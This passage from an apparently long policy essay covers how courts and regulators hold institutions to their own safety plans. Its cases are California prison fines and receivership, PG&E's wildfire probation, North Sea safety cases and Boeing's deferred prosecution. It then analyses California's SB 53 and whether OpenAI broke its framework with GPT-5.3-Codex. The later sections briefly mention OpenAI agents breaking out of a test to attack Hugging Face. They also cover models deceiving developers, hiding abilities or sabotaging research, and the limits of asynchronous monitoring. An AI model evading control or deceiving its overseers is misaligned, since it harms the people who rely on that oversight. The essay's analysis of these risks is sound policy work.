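To avoid paying anything, the state also argued that fines this large were really criminal punishment, so it was entitled to a jury trial and proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the Ninth Circuit had agreed, judges would find it far harder to fine an institution for ignoring a long, complicated order.

Whether a contempt fine is civil or criminal depends mainly on whether the party could have avoided it by obeying. A fixed fine for something already done is a punishment and therefore criminal, while a fine announced in advance for each future month of disobedience is pressure to comply and therefore civil. Mueller had announced her fines in advance, and the Ninth Circuit calculated that the state had four months to avoid them. California objected that it couldn't reduce the fines by complying later. The judges replied that one chance was enough, since otherwise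 a party could ignore every deadline and then have its fines cancelled at the end.

It also helped that the two sides had agreed to spend the money on recruiting staff, because the Ninth Circuit could then treat the fines as compensation for the prisoners whom the shortage had harmed.

The Ninth Circuit noticed that Mueller had not explained why she doubled the salaries in setting the fines. The state had not raised this point, but it helped the state more than its own arguments did. A court that sets a fine to secure future obedience has to consider how much harm further disobedience would do, how well the fine is likely to work, and what the defendant can afford. The judges thought it reasonable to take away the salaries that the state saved by leaving posts empty. They could also guess that Mueller doubled them because an employer with an empty post saves on health insurance and pension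 contributions as well. But she had made no findings about how large those savings were.

Suppose a psychologist costs the state $10,000 a month in salary and $4,000 in benefits. If the monthly fine for leaving the post empty equals the salary, the state still saves $4,000 a month, and if the fine is double the salary, the state loses $6,000 a month. A fine of $14,000 would exactly cancel the savings, but a judge can arrive at that figure only by finding out what the benefits cost. Even that fine might not make hiring worthwhile, because the state may have to improve its offices or raise everyone's pay before it can fill the post.

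In March 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding and the part of the fines that matched the salary savings. It cancelled the rest and told the trial court to reconsider the amount. Under the ruling, judges can still impose very large fines on a public body if they announce them in advance and can show how they calculated the amount.

### What the fines achieved

After the ruling, the parties agreed to use the accumulated fines, more than $100 million, for staff bonuses and for supplies to improve care. *Coleman Fines Expenditure Tracking* (California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation, June 2026 edition) records total deposits of about $155.2 million. The department had spent only about $62.5 million of this, or 40%, in the nearly two years since the first deposit in September 2024, and $92.6 million remained.

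Because the fines stay in the prison system, California mainly loses the freedom to spend that money on something else. This probably makes the fines a weaker deterrent, but the money goes towards fixing the problem, which it would not do if it were paid to the federal treasury.

The fines did not bring the vacancy rate down quickly. The Legislative Analyst's Office puts it at 43% in June 2025, after counting contractors who fill in for permanent staff. Its method may differ from the court's, so the figures don't show that vacancies rose from 29% to 43% in a year. The bonuses had also had little time to work, but the rate was still far above 10% two years after the fines began to build up.

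Since April 2023, Mueller had also been imposing a much smaller fine on the state, $1,000 a day, for failing to carry out suicide-prevention measures. A court expert reported in September 2025 that the state was still not complying, according to Abridged's *A new Sacramento judge will oversee decades-old mental health case for prisons* (2025). The suicide rate in 2024 was the highest on record.

### When the court replaces the managers

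On the day of the Ninth Circuit's ruling, Mueller published an order naming Colette Peters, a former director of the federal prison system, as "receiver-nominee". The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that three earlier candidates had passed up the job. Peters spent four months studying the prisons and writing a plan, the Receiver's *Achieving and Sustaining a Constitutionally Adequate Mental Health Care System* (2025). The court adopted it, and she took over as receiver on 1 September 2025.

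Courts appoint a receiver only as a last resort. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, a court must find that prisoners face grave and immediate harm, that it has exhausted milder remedies, and that a receiver can fix the problems quickly. Judge Mueller had a long record to rely on, and she counted more than 250 court orders in thirty years and 18 unsuccessful appeals by the state in the last eight.

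The special master could only monitor and recommend, but Peters runs the service. She can hire, fire and discipline state employees, negotiate with unions and dispose of state property. The legislature still controls the budget and can reject her spending proposals, so she cannot award herself the money the plan requires.

The state's lawyers argued that Mueller had no legal grounds for appointing a receiver, but California gave up control of the service without appealing. She had given the state a reason not to appeal by suspending the contempt fines and promising no new contempt proceedings while the receiver was at work.

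For almost thirty years the court tried to make the state carry out policies that the state had helped to write. Now an officer of the court writes the new plan and carries it out. Peters called her estimate of five to seven years "very optimistic", and she expects to spend more than $41 million a year, mostly on permanent bonuses of up to $20,000 for mental health staff.

Her early work has mainly been preparation. The Office of the Receiver's *Receiver's First Quarterly Report* (2026), which covers the period up to January 2026, describes new advisers, prison visits and a schedule of about two dozen audits for the rest of the year. The number of prisons using "triage plans", which staff shortages had made necessary, fell from seven to three. The report gives no new vacancy rate. The new managers must still meet the target that the old ones kept missing, which is to fill 90% of posts, now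 at every prison.

Arizona's prisons reached the same point by a somewhat different path. Prisoners there sued over health care in 2012. The state signed a settlement with 103 specific requirements in 2014, and the court approved it in 2015. *Federal judge orders takeover of Arizona prison health care system* (Riley, 2026) reports that over the next six years the court dealt with twelve motions to enforce the settlement, held the prison department in contempt twice and imposed millions of dollars in fines. The judge, Roslyn Silver, then threw out the settlement and, after a trial, replaced it with an injunction. When monitors found that care was still "wholly inadequate", she decided to appoint a receiver. The department objected that this was premature less than two years after the injunction.

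California's main dispute was over one number and Arizona's settlement had 103 requirements, but neither state complied, which suggests that precise wording is not enough. The courts in both states had little trouble establishing a breach, but doing so gave them no way to recruit a psychologist or run a clinic, so both judges eventually turned to someone with the power to manage.

Arizona's prison department nominated the receiver, former Ohio prison director Annette Chambers-Smith. She took the job in July 2026, although state officials said they would appeal. She has 180 days to write a plan for ending the violations and measuring progress, according to Correctional News' *Federal Judge Appoints Receiver to Oversee Healthcare in Arizona Prisons* (2026).

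## How have private companies been held to their own safety plans?

California's prisons had to follow their own plan because prisoners sued the state and won. Private companies have usually been bound to theirs in other ways. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, had to follow its wildfire plan as part of a criminal sentence. Oil companies in the British North Sea must follow their safety plans as a condition of operating. The aircraft maker Boeing promised prosecutors a compliance programme in exchange for suspending a criminal charge.

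### PG&E's wildfire plan

In 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, and killed eight people. In 2016 a jury convicted the company of knowingly breaking pipeline safety standards and of obstructing the investigation. A judge cannot imprison a company, so the court imposed the maximum fine and the maximum probation term, five years from January 2017, and appointed an independent monitor. Judge William Alsup, who later took over the case, set out this history in *Order Modifying Conditions of Probation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2020).

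PG&E's power lines soon proved more dangerous than its pipelines. According to the state fire agency, the company started 17 of the 21 major fires in California's wine country in October 2017, and those 17 killed 22 people. In November 2018 a worn hook broke on a PG&E transmission tower, and a tree fell on another of its lines nearby. The resulting Camp Fire destroyed the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. PG&E later agreed to plead guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter.

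Because PG&E was already on probation, Judge Alsup could impose new conditions without waiting for anyone to sue over the fires. He proposed some in January 2019 and offered to consider adjusting them if the state's utilities regulator or legislature came up with a better plan (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2019). PG&E objected that the conditions would be too expensive, demand superhuman efforts and go beyond state and federal law. In March, Alsup replaced his proposed terms with a requirement to comply fully with existing law and with the targets in PG&E's own wildfire mitigation plan (Reorg, 2019).

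PG&E had just submitted its safety plan to the state regulator, so it would have had difficulty arguing that meeting the plan's targets required superhuman effort. The targets were also specific. According to KQED, PG&E intended to spend at least $1.7 billion in 2019 on work that included removing 375,000 potentially dangerous trees and clearing vegetation from 2,450 miles of power lines.

Alsup imposed the conditions in April 2019. PG&E had to meet the targets in its plan and obey the state's tree-clearance laws. Meeting the targets would not excuse breaking those laws, so PG&E could not lower its legal obligations by writing an easy plan. The company also had to keep accurate records and commit enough money and staff to the work. The monitor would inspect power lines without warning and question employees and contractors.

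The conditions' main financial sanction was a ban on paying dividends until PG&E complied with the tree-clearance requirements, and they set no fine for a missed target. PG&E had already suspended its dividend in late 2017, according to infotel.ca (2019), so the ban kept it from resuming payments.

### What the monitor found among the trees

A year later PG&E admitted that it had fallen short and told the court that it was "unable to certify perfect compliance" because its surroundings kept changing. About 22,000 trees that it had itself identified as hazardous still needed work. It had also finished only 80% of an extra round of inspections in areas with a high fire risk, which it blamed on scheduling problems.

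During 2019 the monitor's team inspected more than 550 miles of line in high-risk areas. It found 3,280 risky trees that PG&E's contractors had missed in "enhanced" inspections of the same stretches shortly before. Fifteen of these trees were urgent hazards that could cause deaths, injuries or serious damage.

The records were unreliable too. In ten cases PG&E had recorded tree work that nobody had done. One tree stood within inches of a live wire and had burn marks on its leaves from touching the wire, although contractors had reported finishing work on the tree months earlier. Anyone who checked compliance only by reading PG&E's records would have counted that tree as safe.

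Inspections of the transmission towers had failed in a similar way. Days before the Camp Fire, contractors climbed the towers on the line that later started it and reported no worn hooks. After the fire, inspectors found that 32 hooks on the same line needed immediate replacement. Alsup concluded that PG&E's inspection reports were "a mere courtroom prop".

These findings show a weakness in the plan's targets. They largely measured work done, so a company could clear every mile it promised and still leave dangerous trees standing. The tree-clearance laws addressed the outcome that mattered more directly, but PG&E argued that nobody could comply perfectly in a dense, living forest. Alsup rejected this as an excuse, with good reason given the size of the backlog. Still, PG&E had a point about the standard, because trees grow and fall between inspections, and a rule without exceptions leaves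 even a careful utility in breach some of the time. The court in the California prison case avoided this problem by allowing 10% of posts to stay empty.

### How far the judge could go

PG&E relied on more than 1,000 outside inspectors to find dangerous trees. In April 2020 Alsup ordered the company to also employ its own inspectors to find the trees and check the contractors' work. PG&E asked him to reconsider his new terms, arguing that they would undermine wildfire safety, and he suspended them. Courthouse News reported that he later approved milder conditions that the company, the prosecutors and the monitor had proposed together. PG&E eventually had to hire at least thirty inspectors of its own, and Alsup later regretted not requiring more.

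Alsup had urged PG&E to switch off unsafe lines before windstorms. This measure may have saved the most lives, but it was never part of the 2019 conditions. The company resisted at first, then did so voluntarily, shutting off power eight times in 2019. Crews afterwards found 365 fallen trees and limbs on its lines, and PG&E accepted that 291 of them would probably have caused sparks. That season, fires started by the lower, local lines that most often run among trees killed no one and burned no homes.

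Customers complained about the outages, and PG&E then changed its criteria so that more lines stayed on. In 2020 a tree fell on one of its lines during a windstorm and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. Alsup blamed the weaker criteria. He had urged but had not ordered the shutoffs in 2019, so PG&E could probably relax them without breaching those conditions.

The 2021 Dixie Fire shows another gap between a company's plan and its actions. Early on 13 July, PG&E learned that a dam and a road tunnel had lost power. A tree had fallen on the line, but one of the line's three wires was still live, and current from it slowly heated the tree until it caught fire. PG&E's workers did not reach the spot until late afternoon, and the company left the power on all day, although the only other customer on the line had a battery backup.

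PG&E's 2021 wildfire plan stated that this kind of fault could start a fire, but that did not commit the company to act. An enforcer would have needed the plan to include a rule such as "switch off the line if we cannot find the cause of an outage within an hour".

### Did probation fail?

Judge Alsup wrote that he "must acknowledge failure" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation*, dated 19 January 2022. During its five years on probation, PG&E had started at least 31 wildfires, which killed 113 people and burned nearly 24,000 structures. He estimated that the company was still at least seven years away from clearing its backlog of tree work.

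But these totals are weak evidence of whether binding PG&E to its plan worked. The wine country fires and the Camp Fire account for 107 of the 113 deaths, and both happened before Alsup imposed the condition in April 2019. The later record is not good either, since it includes the Dixie Fire, the second largest in California's history. Weather and the power shutoffs also affected the results, and one company's history is not enough to separate their effects from those of the court's conditions.

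PG&E stressed how much it had changed. It was spending $1.4 billion a year on trimming and removing trees, up from $400 million in 2017, and had replaced much of its board and management, according to Claims Journal's *PG&E's Criminal Probation to End Amid Ongoing Safety Worries* (2022). Its lawyers acknowledged it had more to do. Alsup credited the company with important reforms, including a setting that cuts power faster when something disturbs a line. PG&E introduced the setting while the Dixie Fire was already burning, and Alsup believed it would have prevented that fire. The monitor was less impressed by the change in management, because PG&E was on its fifth chief executive in five years and such turnover makes reform harder.

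Alsup's supervision ended because the probation term ran out. The closest precedent suggested that he could not extend probation beyond five years, though he thought later developments had weakened that precedent. He invited federal prosecutors to ask for an extension, but ABC10 reported that they declined, and he would not act without them. The prison case has no such limit, so that court could still appoint a receiver thirty years after its first ruling.

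California continued to supervise PG&E's wildfire plans. From 2019, state law required the company to write a plan and follow it, whether or not PG&E was on probation. But state approval did not necessarily mean that the company was operating safely. PG&E received a state safety certificate for meeting the statutory requirements at about the time Alsup called it "a continuing menace to California" (Dalton, 2022, *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate*).

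### North Sea safety cases

British offshore law requires a safety plan before production starts, whereas PG&E's plan became binding only after people had died. The British requirement was also a response to a disaster, the explosions and fire that destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in July 1988 and killed 167 people. A public inquiry led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen recommended requiring every operator to submit a *safety case*, a documented argument, with evidence, that its installation is acceptably safe. The government turned this into regulations in 1992 and most recently replaced them in 2015.

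The process now works as follows:

1. The operator writes the safety case. It has to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, assess the risks, and show that its controls and management system are adequate.
2. An independent verifier examines the equipment on which safety depends. The operator must keep a note of any reservations the verifier has about the verification scheme.
3. The operator sends the safety case to the regulator, normally at least six months before production starts.
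4. The regulator decides whether to accept it. Until then the operator may not run the platform.
5. Once production starts, the operator must follow the procedures it described.

If AI developers worked under the same rules, they could not release a model until a regulator had accepted their safety framework.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, told its inspectors that accepting a safety case "does not mean that the installation is safe". Acceptance is a professional judgement that the document makes a reasoned case, according to HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, guidance on an earlier version of the rules. The operator has to show that its arrangements are adequate, but does not have to prove it. HSE bases its decision on the information in the document and does not verify that information at this stage.

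HSE can still reject a poor plan. Under the guidance, a safety case is deficient if its management system is unlikely to keep the operator within the law, or if the operator could reasonably do more to reduce the risks. Unlike the American meat inspectors, HSE judges the plan's quality first and later checks whether the operator follows it.

Regulation 28 of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* requires an operator to ensure that people follow the procedures in its current safety case whenever those procedures may affect health, safety or the environment. An operator that breaches this duty can be prosecuted, even if nobody has been hurt.

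The regulation gives operators two defences, both of which the operator must prove. The first allows for the possibility that the plan is wrong. It applies if following the procedure would not have been in the best interests of health and safety and the operator had no time to revise the safety case first. The second applies if the operator took all reasonable precautions but its procedures failed because somebody else broke certain safety duties.

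HSE told its inspectors to use the duty only for significant matters, not for oversights that pose no serious risk. Inspectors also have to check that they have the latest version of the safety case. Operators can revise their plans, but after a major modification they may not run the changed installation until HSE has accepted the revised case. In its guidance, HSE also discourages exemptions and tells operators to set realistic limits from the start.

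### Using the operator's own words

Suppose an operator promises in its safety case that the crew will test the fire pumps every week. An inspector can ask for the test log. If three weeks are missing, the inspector does not have to prove that weekly testing is the right interval, because the operator chose it. If the operator thinks monthly tests are enough, it should revise the safety case rather than ignore it.

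HSE's inspectors took this approach on Shell's Shearwater platform in April 2023, comparing the company's practice with its 2021 written arrangements for safety-critical equipment. They found that Shell was not following those arrangements, Energy Voice reported. Shell's independent verification had raised concerns, but the company had not assessed them correctly and could not adequately show why it had discounted some of them. Its internal audits had not been effective at catching such problems. Inspectors had found similar issues in August 2022.

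In May, HSE issued Shell an *improvement notice*, an order to correct a breach of the law by a set date. Shell had until 22 August to comply and said it was working on the requirements. The inspectors cited departures from the company's paperwork and also suggested that some of the arrangements might be inadequate.

In December 2019 Petrofac, the contractor responsible for a well at the drilling rig Transocean Leader, received an improvement notice for failing to implement its corporate policy for preventing major accidents, according to *Details for Enforcement Notice No. 33/2019* (2019). It had also failed to set up monitoring that would show whether the policy worked.

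After an accident, prosecutors may not need to rely on the company's safety case. In 2017 a corroded pipe on Shell's Brent Charlie platform leaked about 1,750 kilograms of oil and gas while 176 people were on board. Shell had installed the pipe for short-term use and was supposed to remove it in 2010. The company pleaded guilty to two charges, and in November 2025 a court fined it £560,000, according to HSE's *Shell UK fined £560,000 following major hydrocarbon release*. Both charges were under fire and explosion regulations, which applied regardless of what Shell had promised in its safety case.

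Shell was fined more than eight years after the leak, and £560,000 is a small sum for the company. An improvement notice works much faster. On Shearwater, the deadline for compliance came only about four months after the inspection. A duty to follow the plan is most useful at this earlier stage, before any accident, when an inspector can show only that the company has departed from the plan.

Decades of this regime have not made operators follow their procedures reliably. One example is isolation, which means sealing off part of a plant so that people can work on it safely. In HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025), inspector Scott Templeton said that most British operators' isolation procedures broadly matched official guidance, and the trouble was "that people are not following them". HSE also found that some companies had set lower standards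 than the guidance requires, and that some plant drawings did not match the equipment. In those cases, following the documents exactly could have been dangerous.

Operators also fall behind on maintenance. In January 2023 inspectors counted 28,658 hours of work past its target date on Repsol Sinopec's Montrose platform, nearly half of it safety-critical, according to Energy Voice. A backlog is easier to dispute than a missing pump test, because postponing some work can be sensible, but a regulator can use it to decide where to look before anything breaks.

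### Boeing's compliance programme

A federal judge had far less power over Boeing's promises than Alsup had over PG&E. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The Justice Department investigated and alleged that two Boeing employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration about changes to the aircraft's flight-control software. Pilots' unfamiliarity with those changes caused the crashes, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026).

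In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and filed a *deferred prosecution agreement* the same day. Under such an agreement, prosecutors suspend a criminal charge while the company keeps stated promises. Boeing admitted responsibility and promised to design, implement and enforce a compliance and ethics programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations.

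This programme was narrower than a safety plan because it was meant to stop employees from deceiving regulators and did not prescribe how to build aircraft. But the alleged deception concerned safety information, so preventing such deception might also have made passengers safer.

The case then went through several more stages. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* lists most of them in its chronology.

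| Date | What the Justice Department did | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Charged Boeing and suspended the charge | Approved the agreement; held in 2023 that they could not revise its terms |
| May 2024 | Determined that Boeing had broken the agreement | Had no part in the decision |
| July 2024 | Proposed a plea agreement under which Boeing would plead guilty | Rejected the plea agreement in December 2024 |
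| May 2025 | Agreed not to prosecute and asked to drop the charge | Dismissed the charge in November 2025 |
| 2026 | Opposed the families' challenges | Refused the families' petitions in March and a rehearing in May |

In 2024 the Department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing both to design the programme properly and to carry it out. Prosecutors had therefore judged the quality of the plan as well as the company's compliance with it, and they did not need to convince a judge of either. The breach exposed Boeing to prosecution for the original offence and for any other federal crime that the Department knew about.

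The Department did not have to prosecute after Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement. It chose a *non-prosecution agreement*, in which it agreed to drop the charge in return for new promises from Boeing. The Fifth Circuit put the cost to Boeing at $1.1 billion, plus remedial measures. According to ArcaMax, the company had to pay a fine, add money to a fund for victims' families, and invest in quality and safety programmes.

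Fortune (2025) reported that the Department said a trial might end in a verdict that spared Boeing further punishment. A settlement guaranteed money and reforms. But Boeing had admitted responsibility in 2021, which should have made the case easier to prove. Outsiders cannot tell how large the risk of a trial was, and only the Department could decide whether to take it.

### What the judge could not do

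Prosecutors needed O'Connor's permission to drop the charge. He gave it, although he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". He said he had no authority to reject the government's decision, according to Insurance Journal (2026). He held that the Department had done enough because it had not acted in bad faith and had given more than empty reasons.

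O'Connor could refuse a plea agreement, and did so in December 2024, but he could not make the Department take Boeing to trial or offer a tougher plea. The rejected deal would have given Boeing a criminal conviction, unlike the agreement that replaced it.

The victims' families could do even less. They first challenged the 2021 agreement because the Department had negotiated it without consulting them. O'Connor found that this had violated their rights as crime victims but said he could not review or change the agreement. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court above him, held that it was too early for the families to seek its help. In March 2026 it held that their challenge was moot because Boeing had broken the agreement, which freed the Department from its obligations and left no binding deal to overturn.

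The families' lawyer objected in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the court had first called the challenge premature and then too late. Although he is partisan, his summary is fair. The court answered that the families should challenge the 2025 agreement instead. They had done that too and lost, because the judges found that a video call two weeks before the signing was enough consultation. The judges also held that the law on victims' rights did not let them review whether dismissing the charge served the public interest.

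The Fifth Circuit did not decide whether a court could ever set aside either kind of agreement. It refused to rehear the Boeing case in May 2026 (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

Enforcement of Boeing's new promises depends on the same prosecutors. The Justice Department can bring the old charge again if it decides that Boeing has broken the 2025 agreement, but the crash victims' families cannot force it to act if it decides otherwise or never investigates. California's SB 53 gives the state's attorney general similar control over penalties for AI developers.

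## What does the law now require of AI developers' own frameworks?

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. It was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois now have similar laws, and the European Union regulates many of the same companies under its AI Act.

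### Which developers does SB 53 cover?

How much of the law applies to a company depends on the computing used to train its models and on its revenue, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A *frontier developer* has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

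SB 53 requires only large developers to have a framework. A start-up that trains an enormous model with investors' money, before it has many customers, must still publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty section covers only large developers, so SB 53 sets no fine for a start-up that breaks these duties.

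The state can check a company's revenue fairly easily, but training compute is harder to check because the developer holds the records. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year and aim for ones that outsiders can verify.

### What has to be in the framework?

SB 53 requires the framework to address *catastrophic risk*, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A promise about political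 bias, for example, is probably not enforceable under SB 53 even if the developer includes it in the framework.

The developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects:

1. using national and international standards and the industry's best practices
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them
3. applying safeguards based on the test results
4. reviewing the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
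5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework
7. securing the weights of unreleased models
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing itself so that staff carry out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight

The legislature set no minimum level of protection for any of the subjects a framework must cover. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the law as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). This is slightly too harsh, since a developer can't leave out an awkward subject such as internal use. But Braithwaite wanted legal minimums and an agency that could send weak rules back. SB 53 has neither, and it doesn't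 require developers to file their frameworks with the state.

One argument for writing the law this way, made by the policy analyst Dean Ball, is that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should take the lead. The Midas Project's Gallagher reports this argument in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards but doesn't think the regulated companies should write them either. She prefers the model of American accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules and a federal agency oversees it.

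SB 53 makes developers report on their own compliance. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put this in the model's *system card*, the safety report that developers usually publish with a model. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must keep the full versions for five years.

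### Can a developer change its framework?

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official decides whether the justification is good enough.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model without running a test that it promised to run first. It deletes the promise on Monday, releases the model on Tuesday, and publishes the new framework with its reasons four weeks later, within the 30-day deadline. Whether it complied with its framework on Tuesday depends on whether an unpublished revision counts, which the statute doesn't settle. The attorney general could argue that the law requires compliance with a *published* framework, so the old promise stayed in force until the new version appeared. That seems the better reading, because otherwise a developer could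 excuse almost any breach by pointing to a private revision.

The developer would have a much stronger defence if it had published the change before the release. SB 53 therefore makes dropping a promise embarrassing but not especially difficult.

### Incidents and false statements

A developer must report a *critical safety incident* to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

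- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

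These definitions leave out many incidents that the public would want to know about. For example, without deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that had materialised, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' July attack on Hugging Face only if it fell under the rule on deception. Lawyers could argue over whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely broke out of a badly secured test, and whether the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

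SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. The attorney general doesn't have to show that the framework was a form of advertising or that it mattered to consumers, which avoids a difficulty in the FTC's deception test. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim would not be exempt.

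The exception applies only to statements. Suppose a developer honestly misreads its own framework, skips a safeguard and announces that it has complied. If the misreading was reasonable, the announcement is lawful, but the developer can still be liable for skipping the safeguard.

Under California's SB 53, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Section 22757.15 doesn't provide for an order to run the missing test or withdraw the model, but SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI seeks court orders under such laws, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

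SB 53 creates no inspectors, so the attorney general may depend on employees to report a breach. Under the law, developers must not stop staff who work on critical safety risks from reporting a violation or punish them for doing so. If an employee in this group shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

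### What does SB 53 leave undefined?

SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. If a developer skips five promised tests and then sells the model for a hundred days, a court could count one violation for the release, five for the tests or a hundred for the days. The American oil-spill rules avoided this problem by setting the penalty per day. Nolan reported that penalties under SB 53 might depend partly on how long a breach lasted, but section 22757.15 mentions only severity.

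It is also unclear how precise a commitment must be for a developer to be found in breach of it. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher recounts that Google first told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations still applied, then that it had carried out additional ones. The increase looks material, but the framework sets no numerical threshold, and one benchmark might not be enough to prove materiality in court.

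Even a clear numerical threshold can leave room for dispute about which models it covers. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

SB 53 also does not specify how an enforcer should identify the legally relevant document. Developers publish frameworks, system cards, blog posts and policy pages, and a developer might publish a separate document for legal compliance, as Anthropic did. The statute defines a framework by function, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The attorney general could argue that any published document that fits this definition is part of the framework, whatever its title.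 The developer would reply that the law refers to "a" framework and leaves the developer to write it. If the developer is right, stricter promises in its other documents would be much less enforceable in California.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project soon alleged that the company had left out safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI denied the allegation.

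OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it could carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated that model as High because the company could not rule out that it had this capability.

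OpenAI introduced safeguards against *misuse*, in which people seek the model's help with an attack. For example, it monitored conversations and asked some users to verify their identities. The dispute is over whether the framework required safeguards against *misalignment* when OpenAI's own staff used the model on a large scale. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages research.

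*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post about the 2025 version, interpreted the disputed passage well before the argument began. It listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment as "probably" one of the consequences of High cyber capability. This supports the Midas Project's reading, but the "probably" also gives some support to OpenAI's claim that the passage was unclear.

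OpenAI made that claim in the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and could suggest that High cyber capability alone triggered the safeguards. It said it had meant that the safeguards were needed only when this capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

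If the safeguards were required, OpenAI would have trouble showing that they were in place. Its monitoring of internal use was asynchronous, so it could detect bad behaviour only afterwards. OpenAI concedes in the system card that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it describes how it designed its safeguards and checked that they work. To win, the company would therefore have to rely on the meaning of the clause or on the model's lack of autonomy.

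Critics thought the meaning of the text was plain. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, agreed and concluded that OpenAI had broken its framework.

A court would have to decide how much weight to give the company's intentions. In the Idaho field-burning case, the Ninth Circuit refused to let a state's supposed intention override the plain words of its plan, but that plan had become federal law when the EPA approved it, and nobody approves a framework under SB 53. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they also tend to resolve doubts in the defendant's favour when a law imposes a penalty. It is unclear which of these approaches would prevail here.

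OpenAI is weaker on autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as the TerminalBench benchmark, and on its internal experts' judgement. As Mowshowitz points out, a developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability should treat the model as having it. OpenAI followed this principle for cyber capability but was less strict about autonomy.

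The system card also reports that testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new findings on difficult cyber tasks even after tens of hours of work. This makes it harder to accept a confident conclusion that the model lacked long-range autonomy, though it doesn't prove the model had it, since OpenAI had not settled on a threshold for it.

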